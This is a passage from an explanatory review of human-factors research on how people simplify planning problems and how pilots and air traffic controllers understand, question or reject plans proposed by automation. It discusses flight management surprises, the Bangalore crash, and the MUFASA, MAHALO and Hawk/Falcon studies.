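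Of the participants who found the best set on their first attempt, 31% failed to find it on their second. Murawski and Bossaerts conclude that people mostly did not realise they had found it. Some may have forgotten which items they had chosen, but payment depended on the set's value, so anyone who remembered the set and knew it was the best had a reason to submit it again.

### Choosing what to leave out

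People may also choose what to ignore before they start planning. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, describe someone who plans to pull a coffee table across a living room without thinking about the couch behind them. The plan works in the simplified room they have in mind, but in the real room they back into the couch. The researchers therefore score a simplified picture c by

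VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c).

VOR stands for "value of representation". The plan π_c is the best one in the simplified picture, U is how well that plan works in the real situation, and C is the number of details the person must consider. In the team's maze experiments, each step subtracts one point, as does each obstacle considered. An obstacle taken by itself is therefore worth considering if ignoring it would add more than one step to the route.

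In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles apiece. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that the formula predicted they should consider.

In another experiment, 78 people could see the obstacles only before they started moving. Some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it. Afterwards, the participants saw two obstacles and had to say which had been in the maze. The formula predicted both their accuracy and their confidence, including for the distant obstacles.

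The researchers then checked whether looking at the maze or moving through it could explain the result. One group of 88 people saw the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task. Another 80 followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's route. After accounting for what these two groups remembered, the formula still helped predict what the planners remembered.

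Ho and colleagues leave open how people find a good simplification without first solving the full problem. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose that people add details as they go. In their model, a mental simulation guides where a person looks next, and the person adds the objects that matter for continuing it. The model stores only a small share of the objects but still makes useful predictions.

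### From a reduced problem to a rejected plan

The hardest task in Koenen and Varma's experiment shows how such shortcuts could make a better plan look wrong. The students had ten pink, ten green and ten black blocks and could build three kinds of tower.

| Tower | Pink | Green | Black | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Middle | 2 | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| Right | 0 | 2 | 1 | 100 |

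Students reached the highest possible score, 540, in an average of 1.3 of their three attempts, compared with 2.1 of three for the best solution to the easiest task.

Suppose an operator does this task with a decision aid. She ranks the towers by points and leaves out the supply of blocks. In this simplified problem, the right tower is always the best choice, so she expects to build as many as she can. After five, the green blocks run out and she has 500 points. The aid proposes three right towers and four middle ones, which score 540. This looks like a mistake to her because it uses the 60-point tower four times when a 100-point tower is available.

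She does no better by handling the constraints one after another. If she notices that green blocks are scarce, she will prefer the middle tower, which earns the most points per green block. She builds five middle towers, runs out of pink blocks, then adds two right towers, and again has 500 points. The fifth middle tower earns 60 points but leaves one green block too few for a third right tower, which would have earned 100. She has to consider pink and green together to see this. The van's operator in the previous section made a simpler version of this mistake when she counted only driving time.

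The experiments give good support for the first two steps: people drop constraints or handle them one at a time, and they find plans that are good for the reduced problem. It is an inference that they would then judge a machine's plan by the same reduced problem, because participants in the Minesweeper, maze, knapsack and tower experiments had no decision aid and evaluated only their own solutions.

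There is good reason to doubt the last step, because checking a finished plan can be much easier than finding the best one, as Murawski and Bossaerts note for the knapsack problem. The operator with the blocks could add up both plans in a few seconds and see that 540 is more than 500. She would reject the better plan only if she did not add up both plans in full or did not accept the scoring.

But running through the proposal in her head may not show her why it is better. If people add details only when a mental simulation requires them, as Chen and colleagues propose, she will mainly notice details that affect the proposal. The proposal may be better because her own plan has a problem, such as a shortage of green blocks, which she will discover only by working through that plan as well.

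### When a simplified picture is good enough

An operator who simplifies a problem often loses little. The knapsack participants came within 3% of the best value on average, and they tended to come closest on the problems that the fewest of them solved exactly (a correlation of 0.84 across the eight problems). If finding the last few percent takes an hour, stopping early may be the better decision.

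Experienced operators can also group familiar details into a single unit, which psychologists call a chunk. A dispatcher who knows a housing estate may treat its twelve addresses as one stop. The participants in most of these experiments had no such experience with the task, so the results may underestimate what experts can do. But experience may help less when the details cannot be grouped. The academics in Halford's study were used to the type of data they saw and still could not interpret five-way interactions.

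Experts may also consider things that the software leaves out. *The Path to Crew Autonomy*, a NASA study of novice schedulers, describes how the agency's professional mission planners track the crew's skills and preferences as well as the formal constraints. As with the van's cancelled deadline, an expert who has information that the software lacks may be right to reject its schedule.

### Astronauts who schedule their own work

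NASA has studied scheduling under constraints because communication delays will make it harder for planners on Earth to manage the schedule of a crew on the way to Mars. Professional planners spend weeks preparing schedules for crews on the International Space Station. Marquez, Hillenius and colleagues describe five test sessions in 2017 in which an astronaut on the station rescheduled their own activities, which no astronaut had done before in spaceflight.

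For a more controlled test, Karasinski, Bresina and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Characterization of Scheduling Task Complexity*, recruited 31 novices. One group filled a partly empty schedule, and the other had to fit new high-priority activities into a full one. Either 33% or 66% of the activities had a constraint, always of the same type within a trial:

- a time window, such as between 9:00 and 10:30
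- a resource, such as a communication link
- a piece of equipment that two activities could not use at once
- an order in which two activities had to take place

The software outlined an activity in red when its placement broke a constraint, but it did not propose a schedule. Not all the activities would fit, so participants had to leave some out, starting with the least important.

Participants left significantly more time unused when there were more constraints, but the share of activities they scheduled, weighted by priority, did not change significantly. In 226 of the 248 trials, they scheduled every activity of high or medium priority. The best possible schedule left out two low-priority activities, and most participants left out three or four. In an earlier analysis, the team had found that more constraints generally led to longer working times and more violations. Marquez, Edwards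 and colleagues (2021) also concluded in *Human Performance of Novice Schedulers for Complex Spaceflight Operations Timelines* that novices performed worse with a high number of constraints.

Karasinski and colleagues then tried to predict which problems people would find hard, using a program that built schedules by making random choices. The number of options the program had to consider was not correlated with any measure of human performance. When rescheduling, people found the ordering constraint relatively easy, while the program did worst with it. The researchers think people probably placed the two linked activities one after the other, whereas the program handled them separately. The constraint may have helped people by letting them treat the two activities as a single unit.

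Each trial used only one type of constraint, so the experiment could not show what happens when a time window, a shared treadmill and a required order all affect the same activity. Participants also did not judge any schedules made by a machine.

NASA has since tested two aids with crews who live in a simulated spacecraft on the ground. One marks the times when an activity should not take place, and *Analog Astronaut Self-Scheduling in NASA's HERA Campaign 7* (2025) examines its effect. The other proposes a change when a schedule breaks a constraint, which is closer to an operator's situation with a decision aid. Marquez (2025) reported in a presentation that the team had finished collecting data from these crews but had not yet analysed how well the aids worked. Even the second aid proposes a change only after the software has pointed out an error. A direct test would offer people complete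 schedules, some better than their own and some worse, and measure whether they reject more of the better ones as the number of constraints increases.

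## Pilots' reports of surprise and their explanations of it

Since the 1980s, airline pilots have worked with the flight management system, a computer that stores the route, calculates when the aircraft should climb and descend, and steers it accordingly. Researchers have asked pilots what surprised them about the system, watched them learn to use it, and tested whether they could explain its behaviour.

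### Surprises on the Boeing 737

In Wiener's survey of 757 crews, about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. Because such ratings do not show what happened, Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked 887 pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline to describe actual cases. They received 135 replies, from pilots who averaged 944 hours on the aircraft.

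The most common subject was vertical navigation, the function that calculates and flies the climb and descent. Pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not always anticipate what the aircraft would do. Another 54 reports concerned keyboard entries that the computer rejected, mostly because three slightly different versions of the software were in use. The message "Invalid Entry" did not help pilots find the right format. In 28 reports, the system had changed mode without a pilot command.

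One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without changing the cruise altitude in the computer. When the aircraft later reached the descent point shown on the display, it stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while the crew looked for the reason. By the time they started the descent themselves, they had passed the planned point, so the computer made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path. The rapid descent set off an alert at air traffic control, and the aircraft accelerated to its maximum permitted speed.

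The computer was working from outdated information, like the van planner that still had a cancelled deadline. The crew had failed to enter the change, but the display also showed them a descent point the aircraft was not going to use.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews during fifteen training sessions for the same aircraft. The crews learned the routine tasks quickly, but near the end of the course they still had trouble with unusual situations. A pilot might correctly describe how the automatic throttle behaves during take-off, yet fail to apply this when asked about an aborted take-off. Psychologists call this inert knowledge. It resembles that of the van's operator who knows every figure but has not worked out what follows from them.

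### A mode change on the approach to Bangalore

The same input can have different effects in different modes. Sarter and Woods illustrate this with an airliner that crashed at Bangalore in 1990:

1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of the altitude that the crew had selected, and the autopilot switched by itself to the mode that acquires a selected altitude.
2. The pilot then selected a lower altitude. In that mode, the input also activated another mode, called open descent.
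3. In open descent, the engines go to idle and the autopilot holds the selected speed by raising or lowering the nose. It ignores any altitude limits that the crew has programmed.
4. Without engine power, the aircraft could hold its speed only by descending very fast.
5. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact. The engines were at idle, and there was no time to recover. The aircraft hit the ground short of the runway.

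A pilot who expects no mode change has little reason to check the mode display at that moment. Sarter and Woods think this is why the crew missed the change, although they have to infer what the pilot believed.

This case meets all three conditions that Woods and Sarter later listed. The autopilot changed mode without an immediate instruction, the pilot's mental model apparently did not include the effect of the 200-foot limit, and the feedback did not make the change obvious. The list describes such cases well, but it comes largely from studies of surprises and other difficulties. To learn how much each condition adds to the risk, researchers would also have to count the flights on which the conditions were present but nobody was surprised.

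### Gaps that pilots did not know they had

Sarter and Woods ran a more direct test in which 20 pilots each flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 on regular services, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route.

Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers to take-off power. A pilot who pulls the levers back must also disconnect the automatic throttle, or the levers will move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step, and only three of those realised their mistake when the researchers asked about it. Of the four who included it, one did not know why it was necessary. The pilots only described the procedure,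 so some might have noticed the levers moving in a real take-off.

Later in the flight, the researchers switched off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, and the corresponding marks disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at it.

After the flight, one participant remarked, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods conclude that surveys understate the problem. Pilots cannot report gaps in their knowledge that they have never discovered, and they rarely have to abort a take-off on a regular flight. They can also avoid the functions they understand poorly. Many switched to a simpler control panel when the computer became too complicated or time was short, so they never learned what the computer would have done.

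Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees at least once entered a new target, such as an altitude, without activating a mode to reach it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Only two of the fourteen experienced pilots did this. Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilots who made this mistake were treating the system like a human colleague, who would understand that stating a target means wanting to reach it.

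### Five events to explain

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, gave 202 airline pilots a questionnaire that described unexpected events and asked the pilots to explain them. They used 178 of the questionnaires. All 178 pilots explained the take-off event in the table below, and each of the other events was given to half of them.

An explanation counted as acceptable if it named an accurate cause, even if the pilot did not describe how that cause produced the behaviour. Pilots could give as many explanations as they liked, but gave only 1.5 per event on average.

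| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable | Pilots with no acceptable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam that leads to the runway | It met the beam at too sharp an angle and too high a speed to turn in time | 83% | 9% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | The autopilot had already begun to capture the previous altitude and did not respond to the new one | 49% | 42% |
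| Flew straight ahead after take-off, although the pilot had selected a turn | The autopilot keeps to the runway's direction until it reaches a set height | 48% | 32% |
| Did not follow a change of runway | The change left a gap in the stored route, so the computer held its last heading | 29% | 58% |
| Missed the altitude limits on its descent | Whether it can meet them depends on its position, height and speed, and the computer does not show its calculations | 21% | 61% |

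The paper's abstract gives a range of 19% to 86%, but in its results 19 and 86 are numbers of pilots.

Mauro and colleagues attribute the differences to the complexity of the automation. A pilot flying by hand would also overshoot the radio beam under these conditions, so most pilots could see why the autopilot did. The take-off and altitude events have no equivalent in manual flight, and to explain them a pilot has to remember a rule built into the system. To explain the last two events, a pilot has to know how the computer stores a route and calculates a descent, and the cockpit displays show little of either.

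This ordering is plausible, but five events are too few to separate the possible causes, because the two hardest events involve the most calculation, the least visible data and the least direct control. The questionnaire also described the missed altitude limits vaguely, without giving a position, height or speed.

Neither flight experience nor the source of a pilot's training predicted performance. Captains averaged 9,435 hours in automated aircraft and first officers 2,080, yet rank made no significant difference. Fewer than 5% of the pilots said they knew a small or very small amount about automation. This again suggests that some underestimated the gaps in their knowledge, although the questionnaire did not require the events to match the aircraft they currently flew.

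### How often surprises happen and how they end

de Boer and Dekker used a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, recruited through their union, pilots' websites and briefings before flights. The median pilot was 38 years old, had 7,500 hours of experience and flew 28 flights a month. The survey asked about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 described an event.

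*Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts's main report on the survey, gives an average of about three surprises per pilot per year. Few were serious. In 90% of cases, the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one case led to damage. De Boer and Dekker estimate that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years. These findings fit the pattern that Woods and Sarter found in simulators, airline operations and accident records. They concluded that crews usually recover because their skill makes up for weaknesses in the design, and that accidents require several other things to go wrong as well.

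Some of the events were very minor. One pilot said that entering a new approach while already flying one can make the aircraft turn back towards the starting point. The pilot knew why this happened but was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

The true number may be higher than three a year, because pilots could not report mode changes they never noticed and may have forgotten harmless surprises. But participation was voluntary, and pilots with a good story may have been more willing to answer, which would make the estimate too high. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that volunteering may have biased the estimate. Reports of this kind are better evidence of which types of surprise occur than of how often they occur.

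### Complacency or sensemaking

De Boer and Dekker used the same survey to compare two explanations of automation surprise. Parasuraman and Manzey's model focuses on the individual. In this model, automation that works well leads its users to trust it too much, so they check it less and lose track of what it is doing. Their complacency grows until something contradicts it. The model's remedy is to make people more resistant to complacency.

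Rankin, Woltjer and Field proposed the alternative, which starts with sensemaking, the process by which people fit what they see into their current understanding. People overlook signs that do not fit until the mismatch becomes too large, and then revise their understanding. De Boer and Dekker place this model in a tradition that treats the crew, the displays and the automation as one system, so a surprise is a failure of coordination within it. In this view, the remedy is to consider the whole working situation, including the design, and to prepare crews for ambiguous information.

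De Boer and Dekker counted gaps in a pilot's knowledge as evidence for sensemaking, and only excessive trust and poor awareness as evidence for the complacency model. Their survey therefore did not compare sensemaking with the idea of a faulty mental model.

| Question | Complacency model | Sensemaking model | Survey result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a surprise reduce trust? | It may do so considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, 9% a large reduction |
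| Who or what reveals the problem? | An alert or a colleague | Often the pilot's own observation | 89% noticed it themselves |
| What is the main cause? | Too much trust and poor awareness | Lack of knowledge about the automation in that situation | 63% named a system malfunction, 24% a wrong manual input, 19% a lack of knowledge |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that sensemaking fits better on all three points. The result on trust counts against a strong version of the complacency model. It counts less against a weaker version, because 41% of the pilots reported some loss of trust, and a pilot who had pressed the wrong button had little reason to trust the system less.

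The result on how surprises were discovered is harder to interpret, because the survey asked pilots to recall a moment when they exclaimed at the automation, which favours surprises they noticed themselves. If a colleague corrected a setting before the pilot saw any strange behaviour, the pilot would probably not think of that event. De Boer and Dekker also mention that people may prefer to remember having solved a problem themselves.

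The comparison of causes depends heavily on the 63% who named a malfunction. De Boer and Dekker interpret these answers as misunderstandings, because aircraft systems are very reliable. But a pilot who flies 28 times a month and is surprised three times a year has a surprise only about once every 110 flights, so malfunctions could be rare and still cause a fair share of surprises. The researchers did not check the equipment, so the survey cannot show how often a malfunction was the cause.

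Without those answers, there is little difference between the two models. The paper reports that excessive trust made up 12% of the 315 causes the pilots named, and poor awareness 8%. As shares of the 180 events, these are 21% and 14%, so excessive trust appears about as often as lack of knowledge (19%). When the pilots rated how often each cause contributes in general, on a scale from 1 to 6, lack of knowledge scored slightly higher than excessive trust (3.1 against 2.9).

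Pilots may also be reluctant to call themselves complacent, or unable to tell that they were. Someone who checks a display too infrequently will rarely remember the checks they missed. The complacency model may therefore explain more surprises than the survey suggests, especially those that nobody noticed.

The evidence for faulty mental models is better, whichever of the two theories they belong to. Most of the pilots in the simulator gave an incomplete procedure for abandoning a take-off, and pilots who read the same description of an event differed widely in their ability to explain it. But a mental model can be faulty because the user has had no chance to correct it through using the system. Sarter and Woods argue that poor feedback makes it harder to learn from experience, so a weak display can leave the same gap in a user's understanding for years.

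Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, separates two problems that need different remedies. Training has to give pilots an adequate model of the system, and during the flight they have to find and interpret the information that shows its current state. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, describes an accident that involved older systems still in service and to which the crew's faulty mental model contributed. The crew lacked the information to correct that model, because they had no suitable training or written guidance and were unlikely to have learned about the problem from experience.

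### From an aircraft to a proposed plan

The change of runway and the missed altitude limits are the events closest to the work of a decision aid, because in both the computer calculates a plan from stored data and the user sees mainly the result. They were also the events that the fewest pilots could explain. If the answers to these five questions about aircraft extend to decision aids, operators may have similar trouble with a plan that depends on calculations they never do by hand, and less trouble with one that follows a rule they use themselves.

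Either kind of system can go wrong when its information is outdated. If the 737 crew had been able to review the whole descent in advance, and the proposal had shown the cruise altitude it assumed, they might have noticed that the figure was still 31,000 feet.

Pilots' mode errors are only partly comparable to errors with decision aids. A courier may get a strange route because she forgot to turn off her app's setting for avoiding toll roads, but she sees the route before she drives it.

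None of the pilot studies recorded whether the automation's choice was better than the pilot's, so they cannot show how often skilled operators would reject a better plan.

The rate of surprises is also unlikely to be the same for decision aids. The Dutch pilots reported three surprises a year with a system that mostly follows a route they have already agreed to. A dispatcher who receives a new delivery plan every morning could find something unexpected in each one.

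## Simulator experiments on advice that matches or departs from a controller's own method

Experiments with air traffic controllers come closer to the dispatcher's situation, because a machine proposed a solution and the controller decided whether to use it. The task was to resolve a conflict, a situation in which two aircraft will come too close unless someone intervenes. On long-distance routes, too close means less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. A controller can prevent this by changing either aircraft's direction, speed or altitude. Several solutions usually work, and controllers differ in which they choose.

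Controllers have rejected several earlier aids for this task, and one suspected reason is that the software solved conflicts differently from how they would. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) uses the title phrase to mean how closely a machine's behaviour and apparent method match those of its user. The match can be in product, meaning the solution, or in process, meaning the reasoning behind it. An aid that compares ten thousand routes and proposes the same right turn as the controller matches her in product but not in process. The experiments varied the product because a controller who sees only a proposed turn has to guess at the process.

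### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The European research project MUFASA tested whether controllers would accept advice from a machine that solved conflicts exactly as they did. No program could guarantee such a match, so the researchers disguised recordings of the controllers' own work as machine advice.

Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part. Twelve directed long-distance traffic, three were near the end of their training for it, and one worked in a control tower. They first resolved conflicts without help in two-minute scenarios. Each of four traffic situations appeared four times, rotated and with its entry and exit points renamed.

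After two weeks of preparation, the same controllers returned and worked with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its proposals repeated the controller's own solution to the same situation, and the rest repeated a colleague's. The colleague's solution always worked, but it moved a different aircraft or made a different kind of change. For example, the controller might have turned aircraft B right where the colleague had slowed aircraft A. The researchers told everyone that the proposals would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. Afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

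| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Time to respond when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Time to respond when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The differences in acceptance, agreement and overall response time were statistically significant. The dissertation describes sixteen proposals per controller, which would make 256 in total, but it reports results for 512.

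Traffic affected acceptance about as much as the proposal's origin did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of proposals in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin suggests that, under time pressure, they accepted some proposals without fully evaluating them.

The researchers also varied the aid's authority. If a controller did not answer within fifteen seconds, the proposal lapsed in some runs and the aid carried it out in others. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) point out in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* that earlier studies in several fields had found that people accept automation less when it has more authority to decide. The MUFASA researchers found no such difference, but their controllers seldom let the time run out, so they rarely saw the aid act without their answer.

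Surprisingly, controllers rejected 64 of 256 proposals (25%) that repeated their own solutions, compared with 43.4% of those that repeated a colleague's. If whatever made them reject their own solutions applied equally to their colleagues', it would account for 25 of those 43.4 percentage points. Most rejections of colleagues' solutions would then have had nothing to do with unfamiliarity.

Controllers also took longer to reject a colleague's solution than to reject their own. Westin had expected them to dismiss a colleague's solution quickly because the mismatch would be obvious. He suspects that some of the controllers' own solutions, when replayed, no longer matched what they would do. Alternatively, an unfamiliar solution may take longer to check, which would mean the controllers considered it before rejecting it.

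### Inconsistency, distrust or an unclear display

A follow-up experiment in 2015 tested three possible reasons why controllers had rejected the replays. They might solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, they might distrust machines, or the display might have made the proposals hard to understand. The experiment, reported in Westin, Borst and Hilburn's *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, involved fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees.

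To measure consistency, they gave everyone the same conflict four times among other scenarios. Two aircraft, A and B, were flying towards the same point at a right angle. The results depended on how the researchers described a solution:

- Seven controllers consistently turned an aircraft to the right, but only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right.
- Seven consistently made A pass behind B, and one made B pass behind A.
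- Seven consistently made whichever aircraft they turned pass behind the other, four made it pass in front, and three did each twice.

By at least one of the descriptions, ten controllers did the same thing all four times, and every controller did the same thing at least three times. Three out of four is a weak standard, because a controller who tossed a coin to decide between passing behind and passing in front would meet it 62.5% of the time.

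When the researchers asked the controllers how they would prefer to solve this conflict, none chose to pass A behind B, although half of them had consistently done so. A designer who relies on interviews could therefore build an aid around a method that operators describe but do not use.

Westin later analysed the unaided solutions from all these experiments together. Controllers were consistent in broad choices, such as whether to pass behind or in front, but not in the direction of the turn or its exact angle. A replay fixes all of these. A controller who turned an aircraft by 15 degrees one week may want 25 the next, and in MUFASA she could get that only by rejecting the proposal and entering her own. Inconsistency plausibly explains many of the rejected replays, though the experiment did not prove it.

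To test for distrust, the researchers gave five experienced controllers advice that supposedly came from another controller in some runs and from automation in others. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals. The one they rejected matched the controller's own method and supposedly came from automation. Two of the five said they had accepted proposals they disagreed with. One explained, "I followed/agreed with all suggestions. Had no reason to distrust them."

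In a questionnaire, the group slightly preferred the human adviser and thought its solutions were more like their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels. These attitudes did not show up in which solutions they accepted. But when people accept almost everything, acceptance rates cannot show whether they prefer one adviser to another, or matching advice to differing advice.

The nine trainees tested two displays. One showed which headings were safe at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed this for every speed it could fly. The trainees found the fuller display more helpful for understanding the proposals, but accepted 13 of 18 proposals with each display.

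They accepted 14 of the 18 matching proposals (77.8%) and 12 of the 18 differing ones (66.7%), which was not a significant difference. A rough calculation that treats the 36 answers as independent puts the true difference between 18 percentage points in favour of differing advice and 40 points in favour of matching advice. This range includes both zero and the 18 points that MUFASA found. Westin and colleagues describe the difference as much smaller than MUFASA's, while *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016) calls it similar to earlier results, and the data are consistent with both descriptions.

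The matching proposals may also have failed to match how the trainees worked with the fuller display. The researchers based them on solutions that the trainees had produced with the simpler display, and the trainees tended to change aircraft speeds more often with the fuller one.

### Personal, group and optimised advice

In 2022, a project called MAHALO replaced the recordings with computer models. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports on 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The researchers excluded two because of faulty data, which left 18 in Italy, with an average of 21 years' experience, and 14 in Sweden, with an average of 17.

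Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts unaided, six in each of six traffic situations. Four to six weeks later, they supervised a software agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a turn when it found a conflict. Two of the situations returned nine times each, so every controller received three kinds of advice with three levels of transparency:

- Personal advice followed the pattern of the controller's own solutions.
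- Group advice came from a model that had learned from many controllers' solutions.
- Optimised advice ignored the controllers' preferences. A program that learned by trial and error tried to keep the aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible.

The simplest display showed only a line for the proposed heading. The next added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The fullest also explained the proposal in words, including how far apart the aircraft would pass. Controllers could accept a proposal, alter its angle slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. Only the Swedish controllers could reject it outright.

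| Scenario | Separation planned by the optimised advice (nautical miles) | How much controllers agreed with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Italy A | 6.6 | More with optimised than with personal or group advice |
| Italy B | 7.7 | No significant overall difference between the three |
| Sweden A | 10.7 | More with personal and optimised than with group advice |
| Sweden B | 10.5 | More with personal and group than with optimised advice |

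Controllers did not always prefer the personal advice, which was meant to match their own methods. In the Italy A scenario, they preferred the optimised advice and usually accepted it without changes, while they tended to alter the angle of the other proposals. They also rated the optimised advice as closer than the personal advice to how they would have solved the conflict, although this difference was significant only with the simplest display. The personal advice in that scenario evidently did not capture their method very well.

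The personal models were weak because the learning program needed far more examples than one controller could supply. The researchers instead built them from patterns in each controller's six solutions to the same situation. A few controllers did nearly the same thing every time, but most varied the aircraft, the direction of the turn or the separation. If a controller turned aircraft A to the right four times and aircraft B to the left twice, a model that always proposed the more common solution would be wrong in a third of the cases it was built from. The paper also describes an earlier experiment with twelve novices, in which personal models made better predictions for people who solved conflicts more consistently.

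The optimised advice also differed greatly between the two countries, because the program had different options. In Italy, it proposed a turn of about 15 degrees, 20 seconds into the scenario. In Sweden, it waited 96 to 114 seconds and planned for about twice the minimum separation. The experiment therefore cannot show whether Italian and Swedish controllers differ in their attitude to optimised advice.

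### The distance a controller prefers

The margin that controllers usually left between aircraft explained part of the pattern. The researchers divided controllers into those whose usual margin was closer to that of the optimised advice and those whose margin was farther from it. In Italy B, with the fullest display, the closer group typically left the planned separation unchanged, while the other group changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. The closer group was also more likely to accept the advice as it stood. In Sweden B, both groups reduced the separation, by medians of 1.05 and 3.24 miles.

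The researchers made this comparison after noticing the two habits in the data, and the groups were small. Seven measures, four scenarios and three displays allow 84 comparisons, about four of which would be significant by chance. The paper lists eleven significant differences, ten of which favour the closer group. That is more than expected by chance, although the measures overlap. In Italy B, the two groups differed very little, with the dividing line between 1.0 and 1.1 miles.

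The result still helps explain what controllers notice. A controller can accept a proposal that turns an aircraft they would not have chosen if it leaves the right amount of space, and may still need to change one that turns the aircraft they expected. MUFASA defined a match by the choice of aircraft and the kind and direction of the change, so some solutions it counted as matching may have lacked the feature the controller cared about most.

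Separation could also explain the effect of transparency. Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond better to advice when the display showed more of the basis for it. They found no significant main effect, and the trend was in the opposite direction. In Italy B, agreement with the group advice rose as the display showed more, but agreement with the personal and optimised advice fell.

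The authors think the fuller displays made it easier for controllers to compare the planned separation with the one they preferred. A controller who likes to leave 6 miles might accept a proposal shown as a line on the screen, but change it once she reads that it will leave 10. She then understands the proposal better even though she agrees with it less, so acceptance is a poor measure of whether an explanation works. Other studies of transparency have tested different displays and tasks, so this result may not hold for decision aids in general.

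### From a different plan to a rejected plan

MUFASA gives good evidence that controllers are less likely to accept a solution that differs from their own, but they may still accept it. The Shannon controllers accepted more than half of their colleagues' solutions, and the experienced Swedish controllers in the follow-up accepted all of the differing proposals. In MAHALO, controllers often kept the proposal but altered it. If an aid offers only "accept" and "reject", a controller who disagrees slightly about an angle may reject the whole plan.

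The MUFASA researchers did not score a colleague's solution against the controller's own, so the colleague's could have been better, worse or just as good. It is therefore unclear which rejections discarded a better plan and which were justified.

MAHALO's optimised advice comes closer to a test, but the quality of a plan depends on the formula that produced it. The Swedish version left about 10.5 miles between aircraft when the rule required 5. A wider gap usually needs a longer detour, so controllers who reduced it may have improved the plan even by the program's own goal of keeping deviations small. But the extra margin has some value if a pilot responds late or the wind changes. Without an agreed way to weigh that margin against a longer detour, it is unclear who had the better plan.

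### Programs for resolving conflicts in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has produced more capable programs but little direct evidence about how controllers respond to them. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) cites studies in which programs that learned by trial and error, without being given rules in advance, found solutions at least as good as those of traditional rules. These comparisons depend on what the researchers choose to score, and the score may leave out things controllers require.

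In a British test, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked instructors to grade two programs, Hawk and Falcon, on exercises from the basic course for trainee controllers. Both programs directed simulated traffic themselves rather than advising a person, and neither was a learned model of the kind used in MAHALO. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon repeatedly adjusts its planned routes to find efficient ones that meet the safety and exit requirements.

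In January 2025, each program completed three half-hour exercises. Hawk scored higher for controlling technique because its solutions looked more like those instructors teach. Falcon tended to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. Falcon did better than Hawk at delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed, which its developers had built in as a constraint.

Both programs failed on safety, although neither let two aircraft come too close. Controllers learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, whatever the wind does and however slowly a pilot responds. Both programs sometimes kept aircraft apart without ensuring this. Counting only actual losses of separation would not have revealed the problem. A controller would have been right to reject one of these plans because it departed from normal technique, even though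 she might have had trouble naming the fault at once.

After changes to its rules, Hawk passed in planning, controlling and coordination in August 2025 but failed on safety again. A solution in an expert's familiar style can therefore hide a fault that the operator should catch.

The instructors' grades are reasonably reliable. In a separate check, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by programs. They agreed moderately well, and at least as well about the programs as about the people. But they were judging finished runs, not deciding within seconds whether to use a proposal.

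According to Carvell and colleagues, no system in operation automates controllers' decisions. Existing tools predict flight paths and warn of conflicts but leave the solution to the controller. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution Space Path Planning*, attribute the slow adoption of new algorithms to limited acceptance by controllers. The causes they name are opaque reasoning, missing operational constraints and a poor fit with how controllers think and work. They add that learned methods are hard to certify as safe, and expect their operational use to be a long way off.

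Their own program searches for paths rather than learning from examples. It favors paths with few turns, because controllers and pilots find these practical, and limits how sharply an aircraft may turn. In a test on Dutch airspace, the faster version took an average of 3.69 milliseconds to find a path, quick enough for a controller to try out alternatives. The researchers designed the program to be easier for controllers to understand but did not test this with users.

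### Starting with familiar advice

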